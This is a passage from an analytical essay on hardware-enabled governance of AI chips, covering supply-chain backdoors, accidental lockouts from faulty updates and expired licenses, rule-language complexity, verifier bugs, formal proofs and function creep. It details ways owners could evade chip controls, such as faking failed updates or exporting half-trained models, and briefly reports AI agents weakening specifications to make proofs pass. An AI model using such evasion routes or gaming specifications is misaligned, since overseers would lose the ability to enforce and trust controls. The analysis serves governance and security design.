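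Matching builds also don't help when the source code itself is malicious. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A contributor had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, then disguised part of the backdoor as test files in the public code. Freund noticed only because logging in had become about half a second slower. Aarne and Petrie suggest having rival states design components together and justify every choice to one another, so that a decision with no good explanation stands out. Rival states could develop rulesets the same way, but the process would be slow, and they might have to repeat it for each ruleset.

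### Rival processors on one chip

Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting two guarantee processors on each device, each designed and manufactured by a different bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed. If each bloc also wrote and built its own firmware, a compromised build from one side could not remove the rules, because the other side's processor would still enforce them. Aarne and Petrie guess that the security hardware might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

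This protects against a secret exemption but makes a lockout easier, because an attacker who corrupts either processor can make the two disagree, which stops the chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a version with three processors, in which any two can outvote the third. That version would tolerate one corrupted processor, whether the attacker wanted an exemption or a lockout. But three processors running the same firmware would all accept the same bad update, so the states would need to write three versions of the code that behave identically on every input. That may be feasible for a simple cap on operations but would be much harder for rules meant to recognize dangerous kinds of training.

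### Logs, delays and repairs

A public log would be most useful against an attack like the one on Notepad++. If chips accepted only logged files, an attacker with valid keys could not send a special ruleset to a few data centers without leaving a trace. Web browsers already use public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Offline chips could also rely on a log, since the proof that a file is in the log can be delivered on the same disk as the file.

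Logging an update doesn't show whether it is bad. All 18,000 Orion customers could download the same file, so a log entry would have given them no new information. It would have given outsiders a fixed file to compare with their own builds, so logs work much better when combined with reproducible builds. Someone also has to make the comparison, and with a widely used program, everyone may assume that someone else has.

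If approvers released each ruleset a month before the old one expired, cautious owners could protect themselves by letting others run it first. That delay might have spared many M.E.Doc customers, because NotPetya struck five days after the last backdoored update and several of the versions before it were clean. It would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack, which stayed hidden far longer than a month. Dalrymple's idea of policies that change every ten minutes would leave owners no time to wait.

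Once somebody discovers a hijack, the approvers need a way to remove the bad version from the chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that each operating license specify a minimum ruleset version, so that chips on an older version stop until their owners update. This works only if the hijack has not compromised the part of the chip that enforces the minimum. A hijacked update that rewrote all of the guarantee processor's firmware could ignore the minimum and reject the repair. Updates must therefore be unable to change the code that checks signatures and versions, which means that nobody could remotely fix a flaw in that code.

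### An attacker who can veto the repair

In all the cases above, the victims were still able to fix their software. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility, in which the attacker is a state that can veto updates. The state finds a flaw that frees a very large number of its own chips from the rules, then vetoes any update that would fix it. The other states remain bound by rules that the cheating state can ignore.

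The remaining states could let the ruleset expire, but their own chips would then lock or return to the baseline while the freed chips kept running. Letting a majority approve urgent repairs would remove the cheating state's veto, but it would also let a majority push through a harmful change by calling it a repair. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many key states. With verification-only chips, a state that caught another cheating could stop complying the same day, because its own chips would not prevent it.

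## Faulty updates and missed renewals that disable chips by accident

An accidental lockout can stop chips even when every key is safe and every approver is honest. A faulty update can block work that its approvers meant to allow, or a renewal can fail to reach the chips before the old ruleset or license expires.

Owners avoid faulty updates by installing late, after others have found the bugs, but they avoid missed renewals by installing early. The shorter a ruleset's lifetime, the less time they have to do either. Dalrymple wanted owners to be able to trust that the hardware would cut off their computing only under openly disclosed policies, but either accident could cut it off without any policy calling for it.

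### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion, crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early in the boot process to catch malware that loads at that stage. An error in that part can crash the whole computer.

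Falcon receives two kinds of update. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules to keep up with new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code. A part of Falcon called the interpreter reads them and compares them with activity on the computer.

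In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 values for a rule to check, but the code gave the interpreter only 20. The tests missed the error because every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the interpreter never tried to read the missing value. The first several rules sent to customers had the wildcard too. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific condition in that place. The program that checks rule files before release used the same faulty definition, so it passed the file. On customers' machines, the interpreter read past the end of the 20-value list and crashed Windows.

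The crashes began at 04:09 UTC, according to Intelligent Tech Channels. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) dates the corrected file to 05:27, 78 minutes later, and explains that computers that came online after that had no trouble. CrowdStrike published a manual workaround for some machines that kept crashing before they could download the correction. By July 29, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were online again.

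The crash is relevant to Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that small changes within a fixed range could need fewer signatures than large ones. CrowdStrike's rule files were small changes, and the company released them faster and with less testing than the program that read them. A single number, such as a training cap, is safer to change with fewer signatures because programmers can test both ends of the allowed range in advance. A rule with many conditions is much more like those files.

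If the guarantee processor has to load its current ruleset before it can accept a new one, a ruleset that crashes it also blocks the correction. Technicians would then have to visit every data center. The code that loads and checks updates should therefore start first and work without any ruleset.

### The blank policy entry at Google

The failure at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025, is a closer parallel because it began in Google's policy-checking system, Service Control. This system checks that each request a program sends to a Google Cloud service is authorized and within the customer's limits, much as a guarantee processor would check a computation against its ruleset.

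Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a company whose online checkout failed during the outage, reprints Google's incident report. On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of limit. Engineers released it one region at a time, but no policy used the new limit yet, so the code never ran during the release. On June 12, somebody entered a policy change with unintended blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control in each region read the blank fields, had no code to handle them, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same entry and crashed again.

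Google's engineers had built a "red button" that could switch off the new check. They found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched the check off everywhere within 40. In the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control then all requested policies from the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery in one of those regions took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down its status page.

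A fleet of governed chips could run into the same problems. After a long lockout, every chip might request a license at the same moment, so chips should wait a random and increasing time between attempts. The approvers should also not run their signing systems on the chips those systems license.

Google's main remedy would be harder to apply to chips. Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open", meaning that requests still go through when a check breaks. This suits a company that owns both the servers and the policies. But a chip's owner may want to escape the rules, and if a crashed guarantee processor let all work through, the owner could escape them with any input that crashed it. The chip therefore has to fail closed or drop to its baseline ruleset, so the same bug would do more damage there than it did at Google.

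### Certificates that expired on schedule

On December 6, 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed, including O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. Their shared supplier, the Swedish company Ericsson, attributed the failure to two versions of the software for a node in the core of the network that manages phones' connections (*Update on software issue impacting certain customers*, 2018). Its first analysis pointed to an expired certificate, according to Mobile World Live's *Ericsson takes blame for widespread outages*. A certificate is a signed statement that vouches for a key or a program until a stated date. The software had worked until that date, which was in the certificate from the start.

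Operators running other versions of the software were not affected. Chips under a common ruleset would have less of this protection because they are all meant to run the same rules.

A much larger expiry in 2026 caused little disruption. Secure Boot, a feature of Windows computers, checks the signatures on programs that load before Windows does. Its original certificates dated from 2011. Two expired in June 2026 and the last on October 19 (Pixel Magazine, *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows*, 2026). Computers without the replacements still start and install ordinary updates, but they can no longer receive new protections for the startup process, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026).

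Microsoft could choose this gentle failure because an out-of-date Secure Boot leaves the computer's owner less protected, which gives the owner a reason to update it. The owner of an AI chip might be glad to let its ruleset go out of date, because the ruleset restricts what the owner can do with the chip.

A renewal is an update, so it can be faulty too. Microsoft (2025) warned that in a few cases a computer might fail to start, or might require the recovery key for its encrypted disk, after receiving the new Secure Boot certificates.

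The certificates that let computers connect to Microsoft's update service are due to expire in May and June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) explains that machines without the replacements by then will lose contact with the service, and somebody will have to download the files another way. AI chips could get stuck in the same way. A chip that spent a year in a warehouse might hold only public keys that the approvers have since replaced. It would reject the current ruleset until someone supplied the older update that introduced the new keys. The approvers would therefore need to keep every such update available, and chips would have to accept these updates even after their expiry dates.

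### Which of the November 2026 outages are relevant

Several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies have found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The stated causes differ, and only some are relevant to chip updates.

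The best-known case, the nationwide halt of US flights on November 13, came from hardware. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). The Federal Aviation Administration later said that a newly installed router had overwhelmed its network (Richardson 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*). Neither account involves a rule change or an expired certificate.

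JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, but neither gave enough detail to draw a lesson from. The National Security Agency said that one of its networks went down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had not come back up after security patches that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language used on many websites. If he is right, the NSA's outage is an example of the harm that urgent updates can do, but this explanation rests on his remark alone.

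Microsoft has given the fullest account of such a failure. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 services, including email and Teams, failed in 74 countries on November 12. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a Windows defect that affected only the configuration its email gateways used. The defect came with a July update but did no visible harm until three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had taken some servers out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The affected servers then stopped responding. The defect had stayed hidden for about four months, longer than a ruleset would last on the three-month schedule.

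### How long chips would keep running without renewals

Suppose that every chip has a 90-day license and receives a new one after 45 days, with the renewal dates spread evenly. On any given day, each chip has between 45 and 90 days left on its license. If the signing office stops working, every chip keeps running for 45 days. After that, about 2.2% of the chips (1/45) stop each day, until all of them have stopped by day 90. A 60-day outage would stop a third of the chips.

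If a license lasts L days and chips renew it after r days, the first chip stops L − r days into an outage, and 1/r of all the chips stop each day after that.

| License lifetime | Renewed after | First chips stop | All chips stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Day 45 | Day 90 |
| 90 days | 75 days | Day 15 | Day 90 |
| 7 days | 1 day | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | At once | After 10 minutes |

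If rulesets expire every ten minutes and each new one arrives just as the old one runs out, every chip stops within ten minutes of the signing office failing. Google's engineers, who had prepared for trouble, needed 40 minutes to switch off one faulty check, and CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to replace one file. A signing outage of either length would lock every chip on the ten-minute schedule but none on the 90-day schedule. An office that worked 99.9% of the time would still be down for nearly nine hours a year.

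Staggering renewal dates helps only if the dates differ between clusters. A training run across 10,000 chips normally needs all of them, so if their licenses expired on different days, the first expiry would stop the run. All the chips in one cluster should therefore renew together. If a common ruleset has one expiry date for everybody, a missed renewal stops the whole fleet at once.

The same table also shows the drawback of this safety margin. If the authority refuses to renew an owner's license, the owner can keep using the chips for as long as they would survive an outage, which is between 45 and 90 days in the first row. A government that wants to be able to stop a data center within a day needs licenses that last less than a day, but then a day-long failure at the signing office would stop everyone's chips.

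### Emergency speed and staged release

In a staged release, a company updates a small group of machines first, watches for problems, and then updates larger groups. Google released its new code this way, and CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon at length before release. But both companies sent new rules to all their customers at once, because they kept rules separate from code so that they could change them quickly. CrowdStrike wanted to respond to new attacks, and Google wanted the same limits to apply everywhere. In both cases, a new rule triggered a bug already in the carefully released code.

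The people who approve updates to these chips would be tempted to adopt the same arrangement, releasing firmware slowly and carefully but rulesets quickly. A release in three stages of a week each would take 21 days, far too long for the kind of emergency that Dalrymple has in mind. If a model were escaping human control, a government might reasonably accept the risk that a fast release would stop many harmless computations along with the model.

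Most of the conflict disappears if approvers treat renewals and rule changes separately. A renewal that changes only the expiry date is unlikely to introduce a bug, so approvers can issue it often. Rule changes can go through the stages, and only a sudden new rule would have to skip them.

Approvers could also write emergency rules in advance. A ruleset could include a rule that pauses all training runs above a certain size, tested in stages and left switched off until enough approvers sign an order to use it. Google's engineers likewise built their red button before they needed it. The code that crashed Service Control had sat unused until the day it failed, so an emergency rule would need regular drills, and each drill would briefly stop real work.

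Owners could still block the order to switch on the rule, or an order to shorten their licenses, until those licenses ran out. One compromise would be to require short licenses only for the largest training clusters. A signing failure would then interrupt some training runs, which can resume from a saved copy. Hospitals and companies that only use finished models would keep running under long licenses.

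### Trial groups

After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing its rule files in stages. A new file now goes first to a small group, then to wider and wider ones, with a pause at each step to collect data, and CrowdStrike can withdraw it if problems appear. A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage in July 2024, because the faulty file crashed machines very soon after it reached them.

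Rare faults are much harder to catch. Suppose a new ruleset wrongly blocks one chip in 10,000 each week. A one-week trial on 1,000 chips has only a 9.5% chance of showing the fault, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 chips. Yet the fault would stop a training run on 10,000 chips once a week on average. Petrie and Aarne include a low rate of false alarms among their design goals for this reason, and the rate has to be very low in a large cluster.

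Trials also miss faults that appear only under particular conditions. Google's region-by-region release never ran the code that later failed, and Microsoft's defect appeared only under the load of a busy November day. A small trial of a cap on training runs would have the same weakness, because the blocking code runs only when somebody reaches the cap, and probably nobody in the trial group would. Testers would have to trigger the block on purpose, for example by setting the cap very low on some chips and checking that they stop when they should and accept new work afterwards.

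In another kind of trial, chips enforce the old rules while recording what the new ones would have blocked. Engineers could then find mistaken blocks before the new rules take effect. However, the records would reveal something about the owners' work, so owners would have to trust whoever collected them.

Rival countries that jointly approve updates must also agree on whose chips receive each one first. Those chips risk a lockout and, if the new rule is stricter than the old one, are at a disadvantage until the rest receive it. Each country could volunteer the same share of its chips for the trial. These should be whole clusters, since chips under different rules would be hard to use together on one training run.

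### Returning to the last good version

Many phones and routers keep their previous software and return to it automatically if a new version fails to start. This would also suit a chip whose new ruleset crashes the guarantee processor. But it conflicts with rollback protection, because an owner who preferred the old, looser rules could make the new ruleset look broken, perhaps by cutting the power during its first start.

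An answer on Microsoft's Secure Boot Q&A event page describes a similar conflict on ordinary computers. Once a computer has the new startup program, resetting its firmware to factory settings removes the certificate used to verify that program. The computer then won't start until someone repairs it from a USB stick.

Chip designers could let a chip return automatically to its old ruleset if an update fails, under strict limits. The chip would raise its minimum version number only after the new ruleset had run properly for, say, 24 hours, and it could return only once per new version. The old ruleset would also keep its original expiry date. If the approvers published each new ruleset a month before the old one expired, a dishonest owner who faked a failure could keep using the old rules for at most that month, which the owner could also do by not installing the update.

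Some faults appear only after the 24 hours have passed. The approvers can then sign the old rules again under a higher version number, which rollback protection allows because the file counts as newer. This takes as many signatures as any new ruleset, and collecting them from several governments may take longer than owners can wait. A red button like Google's would be quicker because fewer approvers could switch off a single rule, but a thief would then also need fewer keys to switch it off.

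### Grace periods

A grace period lets a chip keep working for a while after its license expires. By itself, it has no advantage over a longer license, because an owner trying to evade the rules can treat a 90-day license with 30 days' grace as a 120-day license.

A grace period is more useful if the chip behaves differently during it. The chip could warn its operators every hour, or finish the current job and accept no new ones. The Ericsson failure suggests that a warning is worth having, since the expiry date caught several operators unprepared even though it could have been read in advance. Early renewal gives a similar warning. If a chip requests a new license at day 45 and none comes, the owner has another 45 days to complain.

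A grace period could also depend on a signed statement from a separate body that the signing office has broken down. A chip cannot determine by itself whether a license is missing by accident or because the authority refused it, and the statement would provide that information. It would have to list the owners whom the authority had already refused, so that they did not get the grace period too. Any owner who expected a refusal would also have a reason to sabotage the signing office before the refusal came.

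Approvers could instead sign an emergency extension in advance and lock it away for use if a strike or a lost key prevented them from signing. But the attacker in the Drift theft collected approvals signed ahead of time, and anyone who found the extension could use it to keep old rules in force. A short, fixed validity period would limit the damage, but the approvers would have to remember to replace the extension before it expired.

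## Complex rules and the growing amount of code that must be trusted

In the CrowdStrike and Google failures, a new rule triggered a fault in the code that read the rules. A chip needs more of this code as its rule language becomes more expressive, meaning that its rulesets can state a wider range of conditions. Expressiveness is low if the chip has one rule with one adjustable number, and highest if the chip runs any program its approvers sign.

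The trusted computing base is all the hardware and code that must work correctly for a security promise to hold. For a cap on training runs, it includes the guarantee processor, the enclosure, and the code that verifies signatures and counts operations. Every condition added to a rule language needs code to interpret it and code to check whether a workload meets it. A bug in either can let forbidden work through or block permitted work.

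### Four kinds of rule language

One possible rule would cap any single training run at 10^26 operations. The figure became familiar from a US executive order that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than that (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Approvers could impose the cap using any of four kinds of rule language.

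| What an update can contain | The cap of 10^26 operations | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A number within a fixed range | The number changes from 10^27 to 10^26 | The counting code, which stays the same |
| A choice among fixed rules | A switch turns on a cap already stored on the chip | Every stored rule, in every combination |
| Rules in a restricted language | "Block training above 10^26 operations if it uses reinforcement learning" | The interpreter, a way to measure each term, and each new rule |
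| Any program | New firmware counts and blocks however its authors choose | All the code in every update |

A fixed range of caps limits what someone with stolen signing keys can do. If the firmware accepts only caps between 10^25 and 10^28, a thief with every key could block large training runs or effectively remove the cap, but could not spy on owners or add a license requirement. The range also limits the legitimate approvers, who could not set a cap below 10^25 if smaller training runs turned out to be dangerous.

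A set of fixed rules covers more dangers than a single rule, but it is harder to test. Ten on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Engineers would test the common combinations and could easily miss a fault in the rest.

A restricted language lets approvers write rules that nobody thought of when the chip was made, if its vocabulary covers them. But the terms are hard to measure. "Reinforcement learning", for example, means training a model on scored attempts at a task, and a chip can detect only the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building a language for describing workloads and a system for checking the descriptions would take about 20 person-years. They allow about 4 more for basic checks, such as counting operations, and at least 10 to explore harder ones.

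Since a flexHEG accepts new firmware, it belongs with the chips that run any program, even if most of its updates only change a number. The category depends on the largest change that the signatures can authorize. The designers could make firmware much harder to replace than numbers, or impossible to replace, but then a bug in the interpreter would be equally hard to repair.

### Counting to 10^26 on many chips

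Even the cap on operations, which looks like the simplest rule, requires coordination among thousands of chips. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each chip restarts with its memory wiped, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero. The processor then counts the chip's operations using hardware counters or the code the chip runs, or estimates them from its power consumption. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of the count for each contributing chip. The receiving chip's processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count where both list the same chip.

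This merging step prevents double counting in the earlier example, where one chip's result comes back to it from another. The first chip then holds two logs that both list its own 2,000 operations, so it counts those once and adds the second chip's 1,000. Data can therefore circulate through the cluster thousands of times without inflating the total. The log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips in a cluster exchange.

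Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle. A developer could stop just below 10^26 operations, export the half-trained model, and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and sign its hash, or that the chips could accept only data that had existed for some time, such as three months. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30 months.)

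The log also misses operations whose results no chip passed on, because it tracks data from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate training data for a model. A developer could have many chips write solutions to problems and send only the best ones to the chips doing the training, and the log would not count the work spent on the rest.

The cap depends on code for counting, merging logs, encrypting messages between chips and screening outside data. This code stays the same when the approvers change the cap's value, so engineers can test it once and keep it.

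Enforcing a rule about the kind of computation requires a record of the operations themselves, which is far larger than a count of them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes of records per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second, and a million chips would produce records faster than one solid-state drive can store them. The chips would have to divide the checking among themselves, which takes still more code.

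### What "do not train dangerous models" would require

If the approvers wanted to ban training dangerous models of any size, the chips would have to detect training and then evaluate the resulting model. Dalrymple suggests encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, during any training run above a certain size. The chips would release the weights only after the model passed a set of safety tests, including one in which another AI system searches for ways to attack it.

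The trusted computing base would then include the test questions, the scoring program and the attacking AI system, and it would also depend on whoever chose the passing score. Petrie and Aarne consider running a language model on the chip to check workload records for signs of disguise. Outsiders can search the guarantee processor's open-source code for hidden functions, but nobody can inspect a language model's weights that way. An owner could also keep altering a forbidden workload until the model accepted it.

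A language with terms for all this could also express rules with different purposes. It would run into a mathematical limit even when used for its original purpose.

### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what other programs do in every case, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever print the number 7. Any such checker will give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs. If AI chips accept any program as a workload, no rule can separate all the harmful ones from all the harmless ones in advance.

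Many useful rules are still possible. A checker can avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting every program it cannot show to be safe, though this also blocks some harmless work. Designers can also limit what developers may submit. AI chips mostly do a few kinds of mathematical operations on large tables of numbers, so a developer could declare a whole computation before it starts, and the chip could check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne explain that this works for a fixed sequence of steps, but not for models that send each input through different parts of the network depending on what it contains. For those models, the chips could record each operation as it happens, so the checker wouldn't have to predict what the program might do.

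Rice's theorem does not apply to the cap on operations, because a computer can always determine whether a program exceeds 10^26 operations, if only by running it for that long. The chip counts operations and stops at the limit.

For dangerous models, the theorem is probably a smaller obstacle than the current lack of a precise definition of "dangerous". The theorem concerns precise questions that no program can always answer, whereas people who agreed on everything a model could do might still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

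### Flaws in the Linux program checker

Linux has a rule checker that has been in heavy use for years. Linux's eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, for instance to monitor network traffic. Before such a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier examines it and rejects any program that might access memory it shouldn't. Like a guarantee processor, the verifier must check programs that an adversary may have written.

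The verifier rejects any program it cannot show to be safe, which frustrates honest programmers. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space, with the second starting where the first ends. The second record can never run past the end, because the program limits its length to the space left over. But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately and concludes that each could be as high as 800. It therefore calculates that the record could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

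Such complaints and the steady addition of new features have made the verifier grow. In *SafeBPF*, Lim, Prasad and colleagues (2024) counted 5,245 lines of verifier code in March 2019 and 15,274 in May 2024. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025 and traced 520 of them to the verifier. They found most of these in the record of repairs to the kernel's code and only 197 in the public vulnerability database. The total depends on the researchers' judgment of which repairs fixed a security flaw, but counting only public reports would clearly miss many.

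Chen and colleagues describe a flaw that a growing rule language could easily reproduce. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type of pointer (a value that holds a memory address) that could be empty. The eBPF verifier had a list of such types and blocked programs from doing arithmetic on them before checking whether they were empty. Nobody added the new type to the list, and the verifier allowed arithmetic on any type not listed. An attacker could add 1 to an empty pointer while the verifier still treated its value as 0, then use the difference to read and write kernel memory. If approvers added a new term to a chip's rule language, programmers would likewise have to find every check that the term affected. *Code-Survey*, a 2024 analysis of the eBPF code, found that the number of verifier bugs closely followed changes related to eBPF instructions, the vocabulary these programs are written in.

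Lim and colleagues report that most Linux distributions now stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs unless an administrator allows it. Makers of AI chips could not use this remedy, because the chip's owner is both their customer and the person whose programs must be treated as untrusted.

### A faulty rule that ran as written

The eBPF flaws were in the checker, but the rules themselves can also be flawed. Dalrymple wants chips to accept new policies through a mechanism like a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. The best-known smart contract to fail is the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in 2016.

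Members who wanted to leave the DAO could withdraw their share. The contract sent the money before reducing the member's recorded balance. On June 17, 2016, an attacker withdrew money into another contract, which responded to each payment by requesting the next one before the DAO had updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, which was roughly a third of the fund. Ethereum itself worked properly, and the DAO's terms gave its code precedence over any description of it.

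A waiting period kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. In July most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to new software that returned the money to the investors. A minority refused, and their version survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Approvers could not reverse the effects of a faulty chip rule as easily. If the fault let a forbidden training run finish, the chips' owner would have the trained model, and no later update could take back copies of it.

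### Proof as a remedy for bugs

Formal verification is the best answer to concerns about bugs. Programmers write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a mathematical proof that the program does it. A much smaller program then checks every step of the proof. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case within its assumptions.

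Dalrymple's evidence is HACMS, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA that used these methods on vehicles such as drones. He argues that between 2013 and 2017 it showed that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs, so software defenders will eventually beat attackers, except in supply-chain attacks and physical or electromagnetic attacks on the hardware. He also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce.

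The main objection to formal verification used to be the labor it required. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its proof runs to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for the 2024 eBPF verifier would have taken about 35 person-years, and developers change the verifier with every release of the Linux kernel. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) already called keeping the verifier correct "an increasingly daunting task".

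The human effort needed for such proofs fell sharply in 2026. In February, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small AI model could prove 52% of 660 important theorems about seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how, by October, two MIT researchers had directed AI agents to verify an entire kernel, a 6,657-line teaching system called xv6. The work took 102 days, at most a little over half a person-year for the two researchers, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. It also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor.

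The xv6 proof has two advantages for chip rules. It covers the compiled file, so a corrupted compiler could not add a backdoor undetected. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel's source code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, which would be fast enough for rulesets that change every three months.

Proofs could also shrink the trusted computing base. Two recent eBPF projects let a programmer submit a proof along with a program that the verifier would otherwise reject. The kernel only has to check the proof, which the programmer must find. AI chips could similarly require the owner of an unusual workload to supply a proof that it complies. This would also get around Rice's theorem, since the chip would refuse any workload that came without a valid proof.

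But the code that checks the proofs must be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one checker of about 5,000 lines. It accepted some steps without checking them, so an attacker could forge a proof for an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, has its own machine-checked proof and runs 1.3 times as fast. Its users must still trust the C compiler, a description of how the kernel behaves, and the part of the verifier that decides what the programmer has to prove.

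### Whether the specification says what people meant

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so if the specification is wrong, the program can pass the proof and still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. AI agents wrote code for it that passed every proof but was correct only for the smallest key size, because the specification contained the same mistake. Tests with known answers caught the error.

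Such mistakes are common. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that an earlier tool found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an audit of 161 reference specifications for testing AI-written verified code flagged 80 of them at least once as having bugs.

Making proofs easier to produce may even make the problem worse, because people have less reason to read what the machine has proved. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their theorem about crash recovery was empty because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, which left nothing to recover. An agent had noted this in a long design document that they had not read in full. Earlier, agents had sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. According to *AI with Authority, from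 Application to Silicon* (2026), AI has made proofs easier to produce, but "it has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them."

Reading a specification is a lot of work even for a small system. The main theorem about xv6 depends on about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Approvers from rival governments would have to read the same kind of definitions for a guarantee processor and agree on what each one meant.

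Whoever writes the specification for the cap of 10^26 operations would have to decide whether multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and whether to count the discarded practice material that Petrie and Aarne's log leaves out. A proof that the chip counts correctly would not settle either question. They would also have to specify what the chip must allow. The xv6 theorem lists the outputs the system may produce but doesn't require it to produce any. If the specification for an AI chip said only that forbidden work never runs, a chip that blocked everything would satisfy it, and the proof would not protect against a lockout.

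The approvers could write down answers to these questions, but "dangerous" is much harder to define. The FrodoKEM mistake was found because the method has a published standard and test cases with known answers. Nothing similar exists for checking a definition of dangerous models, so a mistaken one could pass every proof and test.

How much new material the approvers must read for each update depends on the rule language. Engineers could prove once that the counting code works for every cap between 10^25 and 10^28, and the approvers could then change the number without a new proof. A restricted language could follow Keel, which stores its mathematical rules in a table so that each new rule needs only a short proof. New firmware might need a new specification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing specifications was the slowest part of their work, with each attempt taking about an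 hour. If policies changed every ten minutes, as Dalrymple proposes, the approvers could safely change only numbers and switches that an earlier proof covered.

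## The spread of chip rules from computing limits to content and customers

A chip that enforces every ruleset exactly as written can still end up enforcing rules that nobody mentioned when governments required the chip. This can happen through function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it, without a new decision of equal weight. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

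A change is transformative in this sense if the system starts doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if people take it for a routine adjustment. According to *TILT seminar*, Tilburg University's announcement of a talk by Koops, function creep differs from innovation because nobody properly acknowledges that the change needs discussion.

Systems can also expand openly. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons program, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, that gives its inspectors much wider access. Each state has to accept the protocol separately, and some have refused, so the inspectors gained this access through decisions as weighty as the ones that first let them in. A new treaty that added a ban on designing pathogens to the rules on AI chips would be a similar expansion. It would be function creep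 if the approvers slipped a filter for copyrighted songs into a quarterly renewal.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, disputes Koops's view. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so creep is how they normally work. This fairly describes a ruleset, which designers make replaceable so that it can take on new functions. But if every new use counts as creep, the term cannot distinguish the Additional Protocol from the hidden song filter.

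### From a training cap to a customer list

The approvers could start with a cap on the size of training runs and add other rules one at a time. Few of these rules would need new hardware on a full flexHEG, which accepts any firmware with enough signatures.

| Rule | New hardware | New code | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cap on training runs | None | None | A signature |
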